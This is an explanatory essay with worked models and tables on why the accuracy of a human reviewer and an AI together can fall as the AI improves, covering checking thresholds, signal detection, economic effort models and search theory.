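# Why the accuracy of a human and an AI together can fall as the AI becomes more accurate

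## What a reviewer adds to an AI's accuracy

When humans review AI output, an AI system produces an answer, draft or recommendation, and a person accepts, corrects or rejects it. Recruiters who use software to score applicants work this way, as do fraud investigators and drivers of partly self-driving cars. The reviewer can also be a second AI system. People add a reviewer hoping that the two together will be more accurate than the AI alone, because the AI gets most cases right and the reviewer catches some of its mistakes.

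How much a reviewer adds to an AI's accuracy depends on how carefully the reviewer checks its answers, which takes time. When the AI is seldom wrong, the reviewer has less reason to spend that time. A better AI can therefore lead to less checking, and under some conditions the reviewer misses a large enough share of the remaining errors that the pair gets more answers wrong than it did with the worse AI.

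### The set-up

A reviewer checks a stream of AI outputs, each either right or wrong. The *AI error rate*, q, is the share that are wrong before review. For each output, the reviewer chooses a *checking effort*, e, which is the time or attention spent looking for an error. The *detection curve*, d, gives the chance that this effort finds an error if the output contains one. This chance is zero with no effort and rises as effort grows.

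Lijo (2026) measured such a curve in *Counting the Bandages*, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The drafts were short briefs with nine figures on three companies' finances, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of the companies' official filings at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. The first lookup helped far more than the average lookup because the reviewer had some idea where to look, and it picked the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have. The percentages are rough because there were only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups.

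The reviewer weighs the effort of checking against the *stakes*, L, which is the loss an undetected error causes the person who decides how hard to check. (The organisation or its customers may lose much more.) If some extra effort raises the chance of detection by a given amount, its expected benefit is q times that amount times L. Because q falls as the AI improves, a better AI weakens the case for checking. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer was told to count a lookup as 3 minutes lost and an undetected error as 600. The first lookup then saves an expected 19 minutes when the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, and about 8 minutes when it is wrong in 4%. At 1% it saves less than 2 minutes, which is less than the 3 minutes lost by doing it.

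The *team error rate*, T, is the share of final outputs that are wrong after review, and *team accuracy* is one minus that. An error survives if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it, so

T = q(1 − d).

This formula assumes that review only removes errors. But reviewers sometimes overrule correct outputs, and if they turn a share f of those into errors, T gains an extra term, (1 − q)f, which can matter. Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 paper on pilots and collision alerts, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, summarizes earlier findings that people working with automation more reliable than themselves did better than they would have alone, but worse than if they had simply followed the machine.

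Without the extra term, T can never exceed q, because a reviewer who only removes errors cannot make the team less accurate than the AI alone. The claim that accuracy can fall is therefore a comparison between a team with a worse AI and a team with a better one.

### The direct part and the effort part

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so the team is wrong in 1% of cases. A new AI is wrong in only 4% of cases, but the reviewer now checks less and catches only half of the errors, so the team is wrong in 2% of cases. If the reviewer had kept checking as before and still caught 90% of the errors, the team would have been wrong in only 0.4% of cases.

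| | AI errors per 1,000 outputs | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, old check | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| New AI, old check | 40 | 90% | 4 |
| New AI, new check | 40 | 50% | 20 |

The step from the first row to the second is the direct part of the change: fewer errors enter, and the reviewer catches the same share of them. It takes the team from 10 errors to 4. The step from the second row to the third is the effort part, where the reviewer lets a larger share through, and it adds 16. If q₀ and d₀ stand for the old error rate and detection rate, and q₁ and d₁ for the new ones, the general form is

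T₁ − T₀ = (q₁ − q₀)(1 − d₀) + q₁(d₀ − d₁).

The first term is negative whenever the AI improves and the reviewer was missing some errors. The second is positive whenever the reviewer catches a smaller share of errors than before. When the change is large, the size of each term depends on which change is counted first. Counting the AI's improvement first gives 6 fewer errors and then 16 more, while counting the drop in the reviewer's effort first gives 40 more and then 30 fewer. The total is 10 more errors either way.

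A quicker test is whether the share of errors the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks. If it does, the team gets worse. Here the AI's error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, while the missed share rose from 10% to 50%, a factor of five. If the reviewer had still caught 75% of the errors, the team's accuracy would have stayed the same.

For small improvements, each percentage point off the AI's error rate q lets the reviewer's detection rate d fall by up to (1 − d)/q percentage points before the team becomes less accurate. The reviewer in the example starts out catching 90% of the errors of an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, so the limit is one point of detection for each point of AI accuracy gained. A reviewer who caught only half of that AI's errors could lose five points of detection for each point gained. The better the reviewer is to begin with, the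 smaller the drop in detection that cancels the AI's improvement.

The argument so far assumes that the detection curve stays the same as the AI improves. If the errors that remain in a better AI's output are also harder to spot, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of them with the same effort, and the team will lose some accuracy for a reason unrelated to the reviewer's choices.

In the example, the AI alone makes 60 fewer errors per thousand outputs, and the reviewer would still catch 90% of errors with the same effort as before. A reviewer can reduce that effort without being lazy or irrational. In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the AI's true error rate and minimises total expected time, including the time later lost to missed errors, still checks less as the AI improves.

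### Alarms and their monitors

The idea that a component can work well alone but poorly as part of a team is older than modern AI. Wickens and Colcombe trace research on human-machine detection teams to a 1964 study by Pollack and Madans, and credit the first detailed analysis to Sorkin and Woods (1985). In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods looked at flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where a machine watches a process and raises an alarm, and a person decides whether anything is wrong.

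Sorkin and Woods used signal detection theory to analyze machine and person as a single system. The theory separates a detector's sensitivity (how well it tells a fault from normal running) from its criterion (how much evidence it takes to trigger a response). Machine and person each receive noisy information about the same process, and their information partly overlaps. Designers usually set the machine's criterion to give the machine alone the best balance between detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair, because the pair's performance depends heavily on how the criterion interacts with the way the person monitors.

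An alarm set to miss almost nothing will often go off without cause, especially where faults are rare. An operator with other work to do then starts to ignore it or respond late, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. According to Wickens and Colcombe's account of the 1985 result, the operator and alarm together may outperform the operator alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

*Cognitive Technologies*, an article by Woods from the same year, applied the same thinking to expert systems, the advice-giving programs of the day. The user of such a program gathers data for it and filters out its bad solutions, and Woods noted that very little was known about how well people do this filtering. A user who can only accept or reject solutions may also come to reject all of them, or never override the program because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. Woods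 proposed judging the system by the joint performance of person and machine, which is what team accuracy measures. He treated the gradual loss of the user's expertise as a related but separate issue.

Neither work describes a team that got worse because its machine became more accurate. Moving an alarm's criterion trades missed faults against false alarms without changing its sensitivity. The later evidence on sensitivity is mostly reassuring. Wickens and Colcombe call it well documented that a more sensitive machine makes the team more sensitive. The 1985 work still supports the narrower point that the best setting for the machine can differ from the best setting for the team, because the person responds to the machine. Explaining how the team's accuracy could fall also requires an account of how the person's effort changes when the machine improves.

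### AI quality and human effort as substitutes

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economists Athey, Bryan and Gans asked when an employer should give the final say to a worker and when to an AI, and whether an AI that predicts better is always worth more to the firm. They adapted a well-known model of authority in organisations by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole.

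An employer faces several projects and cannot tell the good ones from a disastrous one. A worker who puts in effort e finds out what the projects pay with probability e. The burden of this effort on the worker, g(e), rises at an increasing rate. An AI finds out with probability E at no extra cost, and the worker knows E before choosing how hard to work. If neither finds out, the employer chooses a safe project that pays nothing.

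Suppose the employer and the worker want the same project. The worker's effort makes a difference only when the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − E. So the worker adds effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − E)b, where b is what a success is worth to the worker. As E rises, (1 − E)b falls, and so does the worker's effort. Economists call the AI's accuracy and the worker's effort strategic substitutes, because more of one makes the other less worth supplying.

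The AI's failure rate, 1 − E, corresponds to q, the worker's chance of success to d, and b to the stakes L. The chance that both fail is again q(1 − d). Athey and colleagues show that the change in the employer's payoff as E rises has the same two parts, a gain from the AI's extra successes and a loss from the worker's reduced effort. With shared goals, their condition for a better AI always to help is that the worker's chance of success never falls by more than (1 − d)/q points for each point that q falls, which is the rate of exchange given earlier.

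Their worked example violates that condition. If the cost of effort is e²/2 and b equals 1, the worker's best choice is to set d equal to q, and the team error rate becomes q(1 − q). When the AI fails 80% of the time, the team fails 16% of the time. If the AI improves until it fails half the time, the team's failure rate rises to 25%. Further improvement then lowers the team's failure rate, which is back at 16% when the AI fails 20% of the time. Without an AI, the worker in this example would never fail, so any imperfect AI does some harm. Athey and colleagues conclude that, in general, a firm may do better to limit its investment in AI performance so that its workers keep putting in effort.

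In that example the decline happens while the AI is still bad, which doesn't quite fit the paper's image of people who "fall asleep at the wheel" beside an AI that predicts well. Where the decline starts depends on the stakes, because workers with more to lose keep up full effort for longer as the AI improves. If the cost of effort stays the same but b is 10, the worker's chance of success becomes 10q, up to a ceiling of 100%. The team then never fails as long as the AI fails at least 10% of the time. When the AI's failure rate drops to 5%, the team fails in 2.5% of cases, and below that rate the team improves again as the AI approaches perfection.

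The model still doesn't closely match the work of a reviewer who checks an output. The worker chooses how much effort to make before the AI reports anything, so the effort goes into a separate search for the answer, and the worker cannot look harder at a result that seems odd. In the basic version, the AI's failures are also obvious, because it either identifies the good project or offers nothing. A reviewer usually has to find wrong outputs that look right.

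Later authors applied the idea to settings closer to review. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by Bastani and Cachon (2025) on contracts for human overseers, in which vigilance becomes harder to pay for as the AI becomes more reliable. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, credits Athey and colleagues with the idea that AI quality and human effort may be substitutes, and applies it to a recruiter who sees the AI's signal first and then decides whether a check is worth the effort.

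## Check or accept: a sure check at a fixed price

The simplest model of that decision gives the reviewer two options. Checking an output costs C and always finds the error if there is one. Accepting the output costs nothing at the time, but an error that gets through later costs L. Accepting has an expected cost of qL, so the reviewer does best to check whenever qL exceeds C, which means whenever

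q > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the *checking threshold*, the AI error rate below which the reviewer is better off not checking. If a check takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes an hour, the threshold is 5%.

The rule is older than modern AI. Weather forecasters call it the cost-loss model, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. Here C is the price of a precaution, such as gritting a road, L is the loss if ice forms on an untreated road, and the probability comes from the forecast. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. A user should take it whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derived the same rule for readers of scientific papers, who stop verifying an author's work once the chance that it is wrong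 falls below the cost of verifying it divided by the damage a wrong result would do.

### The cliff

With a threshold of 5%, the reviewer checks everything when the AI is wrong in 5.1% of cases, and the team's error rate is 0. When the AI's error rate falls to 4.9%, the reviewer stops checking and the team's error rate rises to 4.9%. Below the threshold, the team's error rate equals the AI's, so the team is less accurate with an AI that is wrong in 0.1% of cases than with one that is wrong in half of them. The team's error rate returns to 0 only if the AI is never wrong.

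The effort part accounts for all 4.9 points of this change. The direct part is zero because the reviewer was already catching every error.

The reviewer's total time lost to checks and errors does not jump when the reviewer stops checking. If a check takes 3 minutes and an error wastes 60, a reviewer with 1,000 outputs spends 3,000 minutes checking them all when the AI's error rate is 5.1%. At 4.9%, the reviewer checks none and loses 49 × 60 = 2,940 minutes to errors. The switch saves an hour, but the number of wrong outputs rises from 0 to 49. If L includes everyone's losses from an error, this is a sensible trade, and the drop in accuracy is a problem only for someone who cares about accuracy for its own sake or bears losses that the reviewer ignores.

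In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers made something close to this all-or-nothing choice. At the prices Lijo set, looking up all nine lines was worthwhile only when the AI error rate was above 4.5%. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it looked up either no lines or all nine in 96% of its reviews. It always checked all nine at an error rate of 10% or more, and did so in 54% of reviews at 5%. At 2%, it checked none in three out of four reviews.

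The experiment couldn't measure the resulting sudden rise in team errors, because the drafts for the 2% condition included no faulty ones and those for the 5% condition included just one. But the reviewer's choices give a rough estimate. If the reviews that skipped lines had caught nothing, the team error rate would have been 0 when the AI's error rate was 10%, about 2.3% when it was 5%, and between 1.5% and 2% when it was 2%. The reviewer's prompt listed its costs, and it often wrote out the comparison, so these results are evidence that a model will follow the rule when given the numbers, but they are little evidence of how people choose.

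Assuming a perfect check makes the drop in accuracy look worse than it would usually be. Kuhle notes in passing how the payoffs change if a check finds an error only with some probability η. Each check then prevents less loss on average, so the threshold rises to C/(ηL). If C/L is 5% and a check finds 80% of errors, the reviewer stops checking at an AI error rate of 6.25%. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the team is wrong 4% of the time. As the AI improves, the team's error rate falls to 1.25%, jumps to 6.25% when the checks stop, and then falls again. Once the AI is wrong in fewer than 1.25% of cases, the team is more accurate than it ever was while the reviewer was checking. This can't happen with a perfect check, because the team makes no errors while the reviewer is checking.

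The price of a check, C, may also change. In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of attention, and AI makes papers easier to write. With more papers and the same attention, the price of verifying one rises, and readers start to trust authors whose work they used to check. They can also ignore a paper whose author is too unreliable to be worth checking, an option the basic model leaves out. As the effort of writing approaches zero, readers verify almost nothing. If a wrong result does twice as much damage as a right one does good, they then use every paper with at least a two-thirds chance of being right and ignore the others. So an AI that produces more output can reduce checking by raising C, even if q stays the same. The effect reverses if AI reduces the effort of verifying faster than the effort of writing.

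Abrupt switches can also occur where effort varies by degrees. In the model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker chooses what share of tasks to delegate to an AI and how hard to verify the results. For any given level of verification, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share delegated, so the best share is either none or all. A tiny change in the AI's ability can therefore move the worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every one, possibly without checking. In the paper's numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%, so delegating everything unchecked would lower the success rate by ten percentage points.

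### Reviewers with different thresholds

Reviewers in a real organisation won't all stop checking at the same point, because some are busier than others and some handle outputs where an error does more harm. The ratios Richardson collected for weather decisions give an idea of the spread: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on an aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

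Let F(q) be the share of reviewers whose threshold is below q. Those reviewers check, and the others accept everything. If reviewers get similar outputs, the team error rate is the AI error rate times the share of outputs that nobody checks:

T = q(1 − F(q)).

Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. Then F(q) = 5q in that range, and T = q(1 − 5q). When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, everybody checks and no errors get through. As the AI's error rate falls to 10%, half of the reviewers stop checking, and the team error rate rises gradually to 5%. After that, the team error rate falls, because the AI's improvement outweighs the loss of the remaining checkers.

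The amount of smoothing depends on how widely the thresholds differ. The table compares this group with a group whose reviewers all have a threshold of 5% and a group whose thresholds are spread evenly between 4% and 6%.

| AI error rate | Team error rate, all thresholds 5% | Thresholds 4% to 6% | Thresholds 0 to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
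| 5.5% | 0 | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

In the narrow group, the team's error rate rises nearly as steeply as at the cliff. When the AI's error rate falls from 6% to 4%, the team's rises from 0% to 4%.

The general condition comes from differentiating T. If f is the density of thresholds, a small improvement in the AI makes the team less accurate when

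q f(q) / (1 − F(q)) > 1.

By the earlier test, the accuracy of the human and AI together falls if the share of unchecked outputs grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate, q, shrinks. For thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 20%, this happens when q is above 10%.

The same expression appears in pricing. A seller who charges p sells to the buyers who are willing to pay at least p, so revenue per potential buyer is p(1 − F(p)), where F is now the distribution of the most each buyer would pay. The price corresponds to the AI error rate, and sales correspond to unchecked outputs. The ratio in the condition above is called the generalized failure rate, a name Lariviere and Porteus gave it in 2001. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) explains that in pricing this ratio equals the elasticity of demand. According to *A Class of Distributions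 for Linear Demand Markets* (2018), the seller has a single best price if the ratio never falls as the price rises and eventually exceeds 1. At that price, the ratio equals 1.

For many ordinary distributions of reviewers' thresholds, the team error rate therefore has a single peak, where the ratio equals 1. It can have more than one peak if reviewers fall into separate groups. Suppose half of them have a threshold of 10% and half have a threshold of 2%. As the AI improves, the team error rate jumps to 5% when the first group stops checking, falls to 1%, and then jumps to 2% when the second group stops.

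If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum m, the team's error rate peaks at m/4, when the AI's error rate is m/2. If thresholds cover the whole range from 0 to 100%, the peak comes when the AI is wrong half the time, and any improvement beyond that point lowers the team's error rate. Richardson thinks low cost-loss ratios are more common than high ones. If that is also true of checking AI, the peak would come at a much lower AI error rate, where the AI already looks good enough to use.

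### When the AI's confidence varies

So far, the reviewer has known only the AI's average error rate. Most systems also give some indication of how reliable each output is, so the reviewer can check the doubtful ones and accept the rest. Dell'Acqua modeled this in a paper that Harvard's HBS AI Institute lists as a 2022 working paper.

A recruiter has to decide whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. Before the recruiter knows anything else, the chance that the candidate is good is p. An AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Scores follow the density a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and its mirror image, a·(1−s)^(a−1), for bad ones, where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score gives no information. As a increases without limit, good candidates' scores approach 1 and bad candidates' scores approach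 0.

After seeing the score, the recruiter works out the chance that the candidate is good using Bayes' rule:

P(good | s) = s^(a−1)·p / [s^(a−1)·p + (1−s)^(a−1)·(1−p)].

Dell'Acqua first proves a lemma about this formula. When the AI becomes more precise, the same score moves the recruiter's estimate further, up if the score is above one half and down if it is below, and so leaves less doubt.

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0. The recruiter can pay C, between 0 and one half, to find out for certain whether the candidate is good, which guarantees a payoff of 1 − C. Choosing the more likely answer without checking has an expected payoff equal to the probability that it is correct. So the recruiter checks only when P(good | s) lies between C and 1 − C, and otherwise follows the AI. This is the C/L rule with L = 1, now applied to each candidate's own chance of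 error.

Dell'Acqua's main theorem is that a more precise AI can lead to less accurate decisions. In the proof, the recruiter checks everyone if the AI is worthless and nobody if it is perfect, and is always right in both cases. For any precision in between, some scores are so close to 0 or 1 that the recruiter accepts the AI's answer without checking, and a few of those answers are wrong. As the AI becomes more precise, team accuracy therefore falls from 100% and then returns to it, which Dell'Acqua describes as a U shape.

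The proof doesn't say how deep the dip is, but one can work it out from the set-up. Let half of the candidates be good, and let C be 0.2. The odds that a candidate is good are then (s/(1−s))^(a−1), and the recruiter skips the check when they are more extreme than 4 to 1 in either direction. On the high side, this happens when s/(1−s) is above r, where r = 4^(1/(a−1)). A bad candidate gets such a score with probability (1/(1+r))^a, and a good candidate is equally likely to get a misleadingly low one. This gives

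T = (1/(1+r))^a.

The AI alone, calling everyone with a score above one half good, is wrong with probability (1/2)^a. These are the results for five levels of precision:

| Precision a | AI alone is right | Candidates not checked | AI wrong among those | Team is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 10% | 14.1% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 40% | 10.0% | 96.0% |
| 2.3 | 79.7% | 54% | 8.1% | 95.6% |
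| 3 | 87.5% | 74% | 5.0% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 94% | 1.3% | 98.8% |

The team error rate is the share of candidates not checked times the share of those that the AI gets wrong. From the first row to the second, the unchecked share grows fourfold while the error rate among unchecked candidates falls by less than a third, so more errors get through. Between the last two rows, the unchecked share can grow only a little while the error rate among unchecked candidates falls by almost three quarters, so fewer errors get through. The team is least accurate when the AI alone is right about 80% of the time. The AI has to be right about 96% of the time before the team is as accurate as it was with the AI that was right 64.6% of the time.

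Team accuracy dips but never falls below 95.6%, because the AI's confidence varies between candidates and the recruiter keeps checking the doubtful ones, where most of the AI's errors are. At a precision of 2.3, the AI gets about 20 candidates in 100 wrong, and the recruiter checks 16 of those. The recruiter also stops checking gradually, since each increase in precision moves only some candidates out of the doubtful range. If the AI had been equally unsure about every candidate, the recruiter would have stopped checking altogether once the AI's accuracy passed 80%, and team accuracy would have dropped from 100% to 80%.

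This also means that a test of the model needs to detect small differences in team accuracy. The imperfect AIs in Dell'Acqua's field experiment were right about 75% and 85% of the time, and in this worked example the team's accuracy with them would be 96.0% and 95.9%. A different C would change the gap, but it would be hard to find one that gives a large gap between two AI accuracies on opposite sides of the dip.

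The recruiter still benefits from every improvement in the AI. Their average payoff, after subtracting the price of checks, rises from 0.81 in the first row to 0.98 in the last. As with the cliff, the person who decides how much to check gains more from the saved effort than they lose from the extra errors.

The U shape depends on the proof's starting assumption that the recruiter checks everyone when the AI is worthless. That is the best choice only if p lies between C and 1 − C. Suppose instead that only one candidate in ten is good, and C is still 0.2. Without a useful score, the recruiter does best to reject everyone unchecked and is right 90% of the time. A better AI picks out candidates worth checking, and by the same formulas team accuracy rises to 92.4% at a precision of 1.5, 95.1% at 2, 97.6% at 3 and 99.3% at 5, with no dip among these values. An AI that mainly shows people where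 to look can increase checking, in which case its accuracy and the reviewer's effort both raise team accuracy.

The U shape also depends on checks being perfect. Dell'Acqua remarks that the curve would look like a J instead if effort made the recruiter more accurate but not infallible. The left end comes down because a team that checks everything still makes mistakes, while a perfect AI still brings the right end to 100%. Suppose, as before, that half of the candidates are good and C is 0.2, but that a check gives the right answer only 95% of the time. The recruiter then checks only when the AI's answer has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Team accuracy is 95% with a worthless AI and falls to about 91% when the AI is right 75% of the time. It recovers to 94% when the AI is right 87.5% of the time and reaches 98% when the AI is right 96.9% of the time. With fallible reviewers, a good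 enough AI therefore makes the team more accurate than any weaker AI did, and how long the team stays in the dip depends on how quickly the AI improves.

### Where the AI is accurate

If reviewers accept the outputs an AI is sure of and deal with the others themselves, its average accuracy no longer settles how well the team does. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built this into a model of their own. A person sees the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the task. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability k when they solve it, they do best to accept whenever

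AI confidence ≥ k − λ/(1 + β).

When the person is always right (k = 1), this reduces to the fixed-price rule, with λ as the price of a check and 1 + β as the loss from an error. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fallible person, even if fully informed and rational, will accept answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are, because their extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. For example, if the person is right 90% of the time and the effort term λ/(1 + β) is 0.1, they switch to accepting once the AI's confidence reaches 80%. On tasks where the AI's confidence is always the same, team accuracy then drops from 90% to 80%, and it stays below 90% until the AI is 90% accurate.

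Bansal and colleagues were more interested in what happens when confidence differs between tasks. Only the AI's accuracy on the answers the person accepts affects the result, because the person solves the other tasks anyway. A more accurate AI can therefore make the team worse even if the person puts in as much effort as before.

Suppose a person has 1,000 tasks and is always right when solving a task themselves, but accepts any AI answer with a confidence of at least 75%. The old AI reaches that confidence on 600 tasks and gets 95% of them right. It gets 60% of the other 400 right, so its overall accuracy is 81%. The person solves those 400, which leaves only the 30 errors among the accepted answers, and the team is right 97% of the time. A new AI is confident about the same 600 tasks but gets 92% of them right, and it gets 70% of the other 400 right. Its overall accuracy rises to 83.2%,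 but the person now accepts 48 wrong answers, and team accuracy falls to 95.2%. The team doesn't benefit from the AI's improvement on the 400 tasks, because the person solves those in both cases, but it is hurt by the AI's slightly lower accuracy on the answers the person accepts.

Bansal and colleagues suggested training AI systems to maximise the team's payoff directly, even if that makes them somewhat less accurate. They tested the idea on two artificial datasets and four real ones covering lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They simulated the person in the model, who was always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier trained this way was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, but the team's expected payoff rose from 0.52 to above 0.6.

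The results on real data were weaker. The expected payoff, which gives the AI credit for the confidence it puts in the correct answer, mostly went up. But when Bansal and colleagues scored the final decisions as right or wrong, the payoff fell on all four real datasets, for both types of model they trained. They found the same mismatch when they searched exhaustively through simple classifiers, so the training method wasn't the only cause. They had no human participants, and they warn that their rule could be dangerous in practice because people who accept every confident answer have no protection against confident mistakes.

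Payoff and accuracy can differ widely, as the credit-risk data show. The standard classifier was right 73% of the time, while the one trained for the team was right only 48% of the time. Training had left the second classifier with low confidence in every case, so the simulated person solved them all. Because that person never makes a mistake, the team's accuracy would have been perfect. The team's payoff, scored on final decisions, still fell from 0.575 to 0.5 because the person spent effort on every case.

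## Partial checking: when lost effort outweighs a better AI

When a check takes a fixed amount of effort, a reviewer has to do all of it or none of it. But most people who read an AI's draft can also check only part of it. They look up two figures out of nine, or spend ten minutes on a contract that would take an hour to read thoroughly. With a better AI, they may check for less time without stopping altogether. Whether the team becomes more or less accurate then depends on what the reviewer would have found in the time they no longer spend checking.

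### When the reviewer stops

Suppose that e minutes of checking cost the reviewer c(e). The average cost of an output is then

qL(1 − d(e)) + c(e),

which is the expected loss from a missed error plus the cost of looking for one. (Finding an error saves a little less than the whole loss, because somebody has to repair it. Lijo subtracts the repair time, and L can stand for what is left.)

Another minute of checking reduces the expected loss by qL·d'(e), where d' is the slope of the detection curve, and adds c'(e), the price of that minute. If the reviewer checks at all, the best place to stop is where the two are equal:

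qL·d'(e) = c'(e).

The team's error rate follows from this with the help of the *hazard rate of detection*, h = d'/(1 − d). This is the chance that the next minute of checking finds an error that is there and that the reviewer has not found yet. Putting h(1 − d) in place of d' gives qL(1 − d)h = c'. Since q(1 − d) is the team error rate T,

T = c'(e) / (L·h(e)).

The AI's error rate no longer appears on the right-hand side, so it affects T only by changing how long the reviewer checks. The reviewer stops when the remaining errors are so rare, or so hard to find, that another minute of checking isn't worth the effort. T is the share of outputs still wrong at that point.

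As the AI improves, the reviewer stops sooner, or at least no later. Lijo proves this for detection curves of any shape, and it also holds if the reviewer merely believes that the AI has improved. A better AI therefore raises T if c'/h is higher at the new, earlier stopping point than at the old one. That happens when the hazard rate grows proportionally faster with effort than the price of a minute does:

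h'/h > c''/c'.

If every minute of checking takes the same effort, the right-hand side is zero and only the hazard rate matters. The table shows three reviewers who lose 600 minutes to each missed error and spend one unit of effort per minute of checking. Each entry gives the best checking time and the resulting team error rate.

| AI error rate | Hazard falls with effort | Hazard is constant | Hazard rises with effort |
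|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.5 min, 4.1% | 15.9 min, 0.83% | 19.6 min, 0.42% |
| 5% | 7.2 min, 2.0% | 9.0 min, 0.83% | 14.8 min, 0.56% |
| 3% | 4.5 min, 1.6% | 6.4 min, 0.83% | 12.1 min, 0.69% |
| 2% | 2.7 min, 1.3% | 4.4 min, 0.83% | no check, 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.5 min, 0.91% | 0.9 min, 0.83% | no check, 1.0% |
| 0.5% | no check, 0.5% | no check, 0.5% | no check, 0.5% |

The detection curves, from left to right, are 1 − 1/(1 + e/5), 1 − exp(−e/5) and 1 − exp(−(e/10)²). The differences between columns depend on the constants in these curves, so the useful comparison is between values in the same column.

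### A constant hazard rate

The constant-hazard curve is d = 1 − exp(−e/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an existing error. It comes from search theory, which the mathematician B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives a simple derivation. A searcher crosses an area A on a path so irregular that its stretches are independent of one another. If the path is divided into n equal stretches that together sweep an area Z, the searcher finds the object on any one stretch with probability Z/(nA). The probability of missing it on all of them is (1 − Z/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−Z/A) as n grows. A searcher who sweeps an area equal to A finds the object only 63% of the time, because the path crosses some places twice and never reaches others. A reviewer searches this way when they skim a draft in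 no particular order and have no better idea after ten minutes of where an error might be.

With this curve, h is always 1/κ, so T = κ/L whatever the AI's error rate. Lijo derives the checking time as κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/L is the checking threshold. In the paper's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, a missed error counts as a loss of 600 minutes and a repair takes 10, so L is 590 and the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer spends 15.8 minutes on each output when the AI is wrong in 20% of cases and 4.3 minutes when it is wrong in 2%. The team is wrong in 0.85% of cases both times, so the more accurate AI saves time without reducing the team's errors.

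Once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, the reviewer accepts everything, and the team's accuracy rises with the AI's. Team accuracy doesn't drop suddenly at this threshold, because checking time has already shrunk to zero by then.

The result is a special case of Koopman's theorem on dividing a limited amount of searching between several places. The best plan leaves every searched place with the same chance of holding the undetected target, and it skips places where the target was unlikely from the start. Checking an error-prone AI is like searching a place where the target is likely to be. It takes longer, but the searcher stops at the same remaining risk.

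If the reviewer can stop early, the team's error rate rises slightly as the AI improves instead of staying flat. In the basic version, the reviewer sets a checking time in advance and reads for that long even after finding an error. In this version, each draft has at most one error and the reviewer stops on finding it. If they find nothing, they keep searching until the chance that the draft is wrong has fallen to q†. Drafts in which they found the error end up right, so T is q† times the share of drafts in which they found nothing. That share grows as the AI improves. In Lijo's example, the team's error rate is 0.60% when the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

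A change in the kind of error has a larger effect. If improving the AI mostly removes its obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may take ten minutes to find on average rather than five. Since T = κ/L, the team error rate doubles to about 1.7%. It stays there as the AI's errors become rarer, until they are too rare to be worth checking for.

### Easy errors first

A constant hazard rate requires every error to be equally hard to find. Suppose that half of the errors take an average of 2 minutes to find and the other half take an average of 20. The hazard rate starts at 0.275 per minute, the average of 1/2 and 1/20. After five minutes, the reviewer has found 92% of the easy errors but only 22% of the hard ones. Most of the remaining errors are hard, so the hazard rate has fallen to 0.093 per minute.

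If a missed error wastes 600 minutes, the reviewer checks for those five minutes when the AI is wrong in 4.2% of cases, and the team is wrong in 1.8%. When the AI's error rate falls to 0.6%, the reviewer stops checking, and the team is wrong in 0.6% of cases. The team improves because most of the lost checking was toward the end, when the reviewer was finding few errors.

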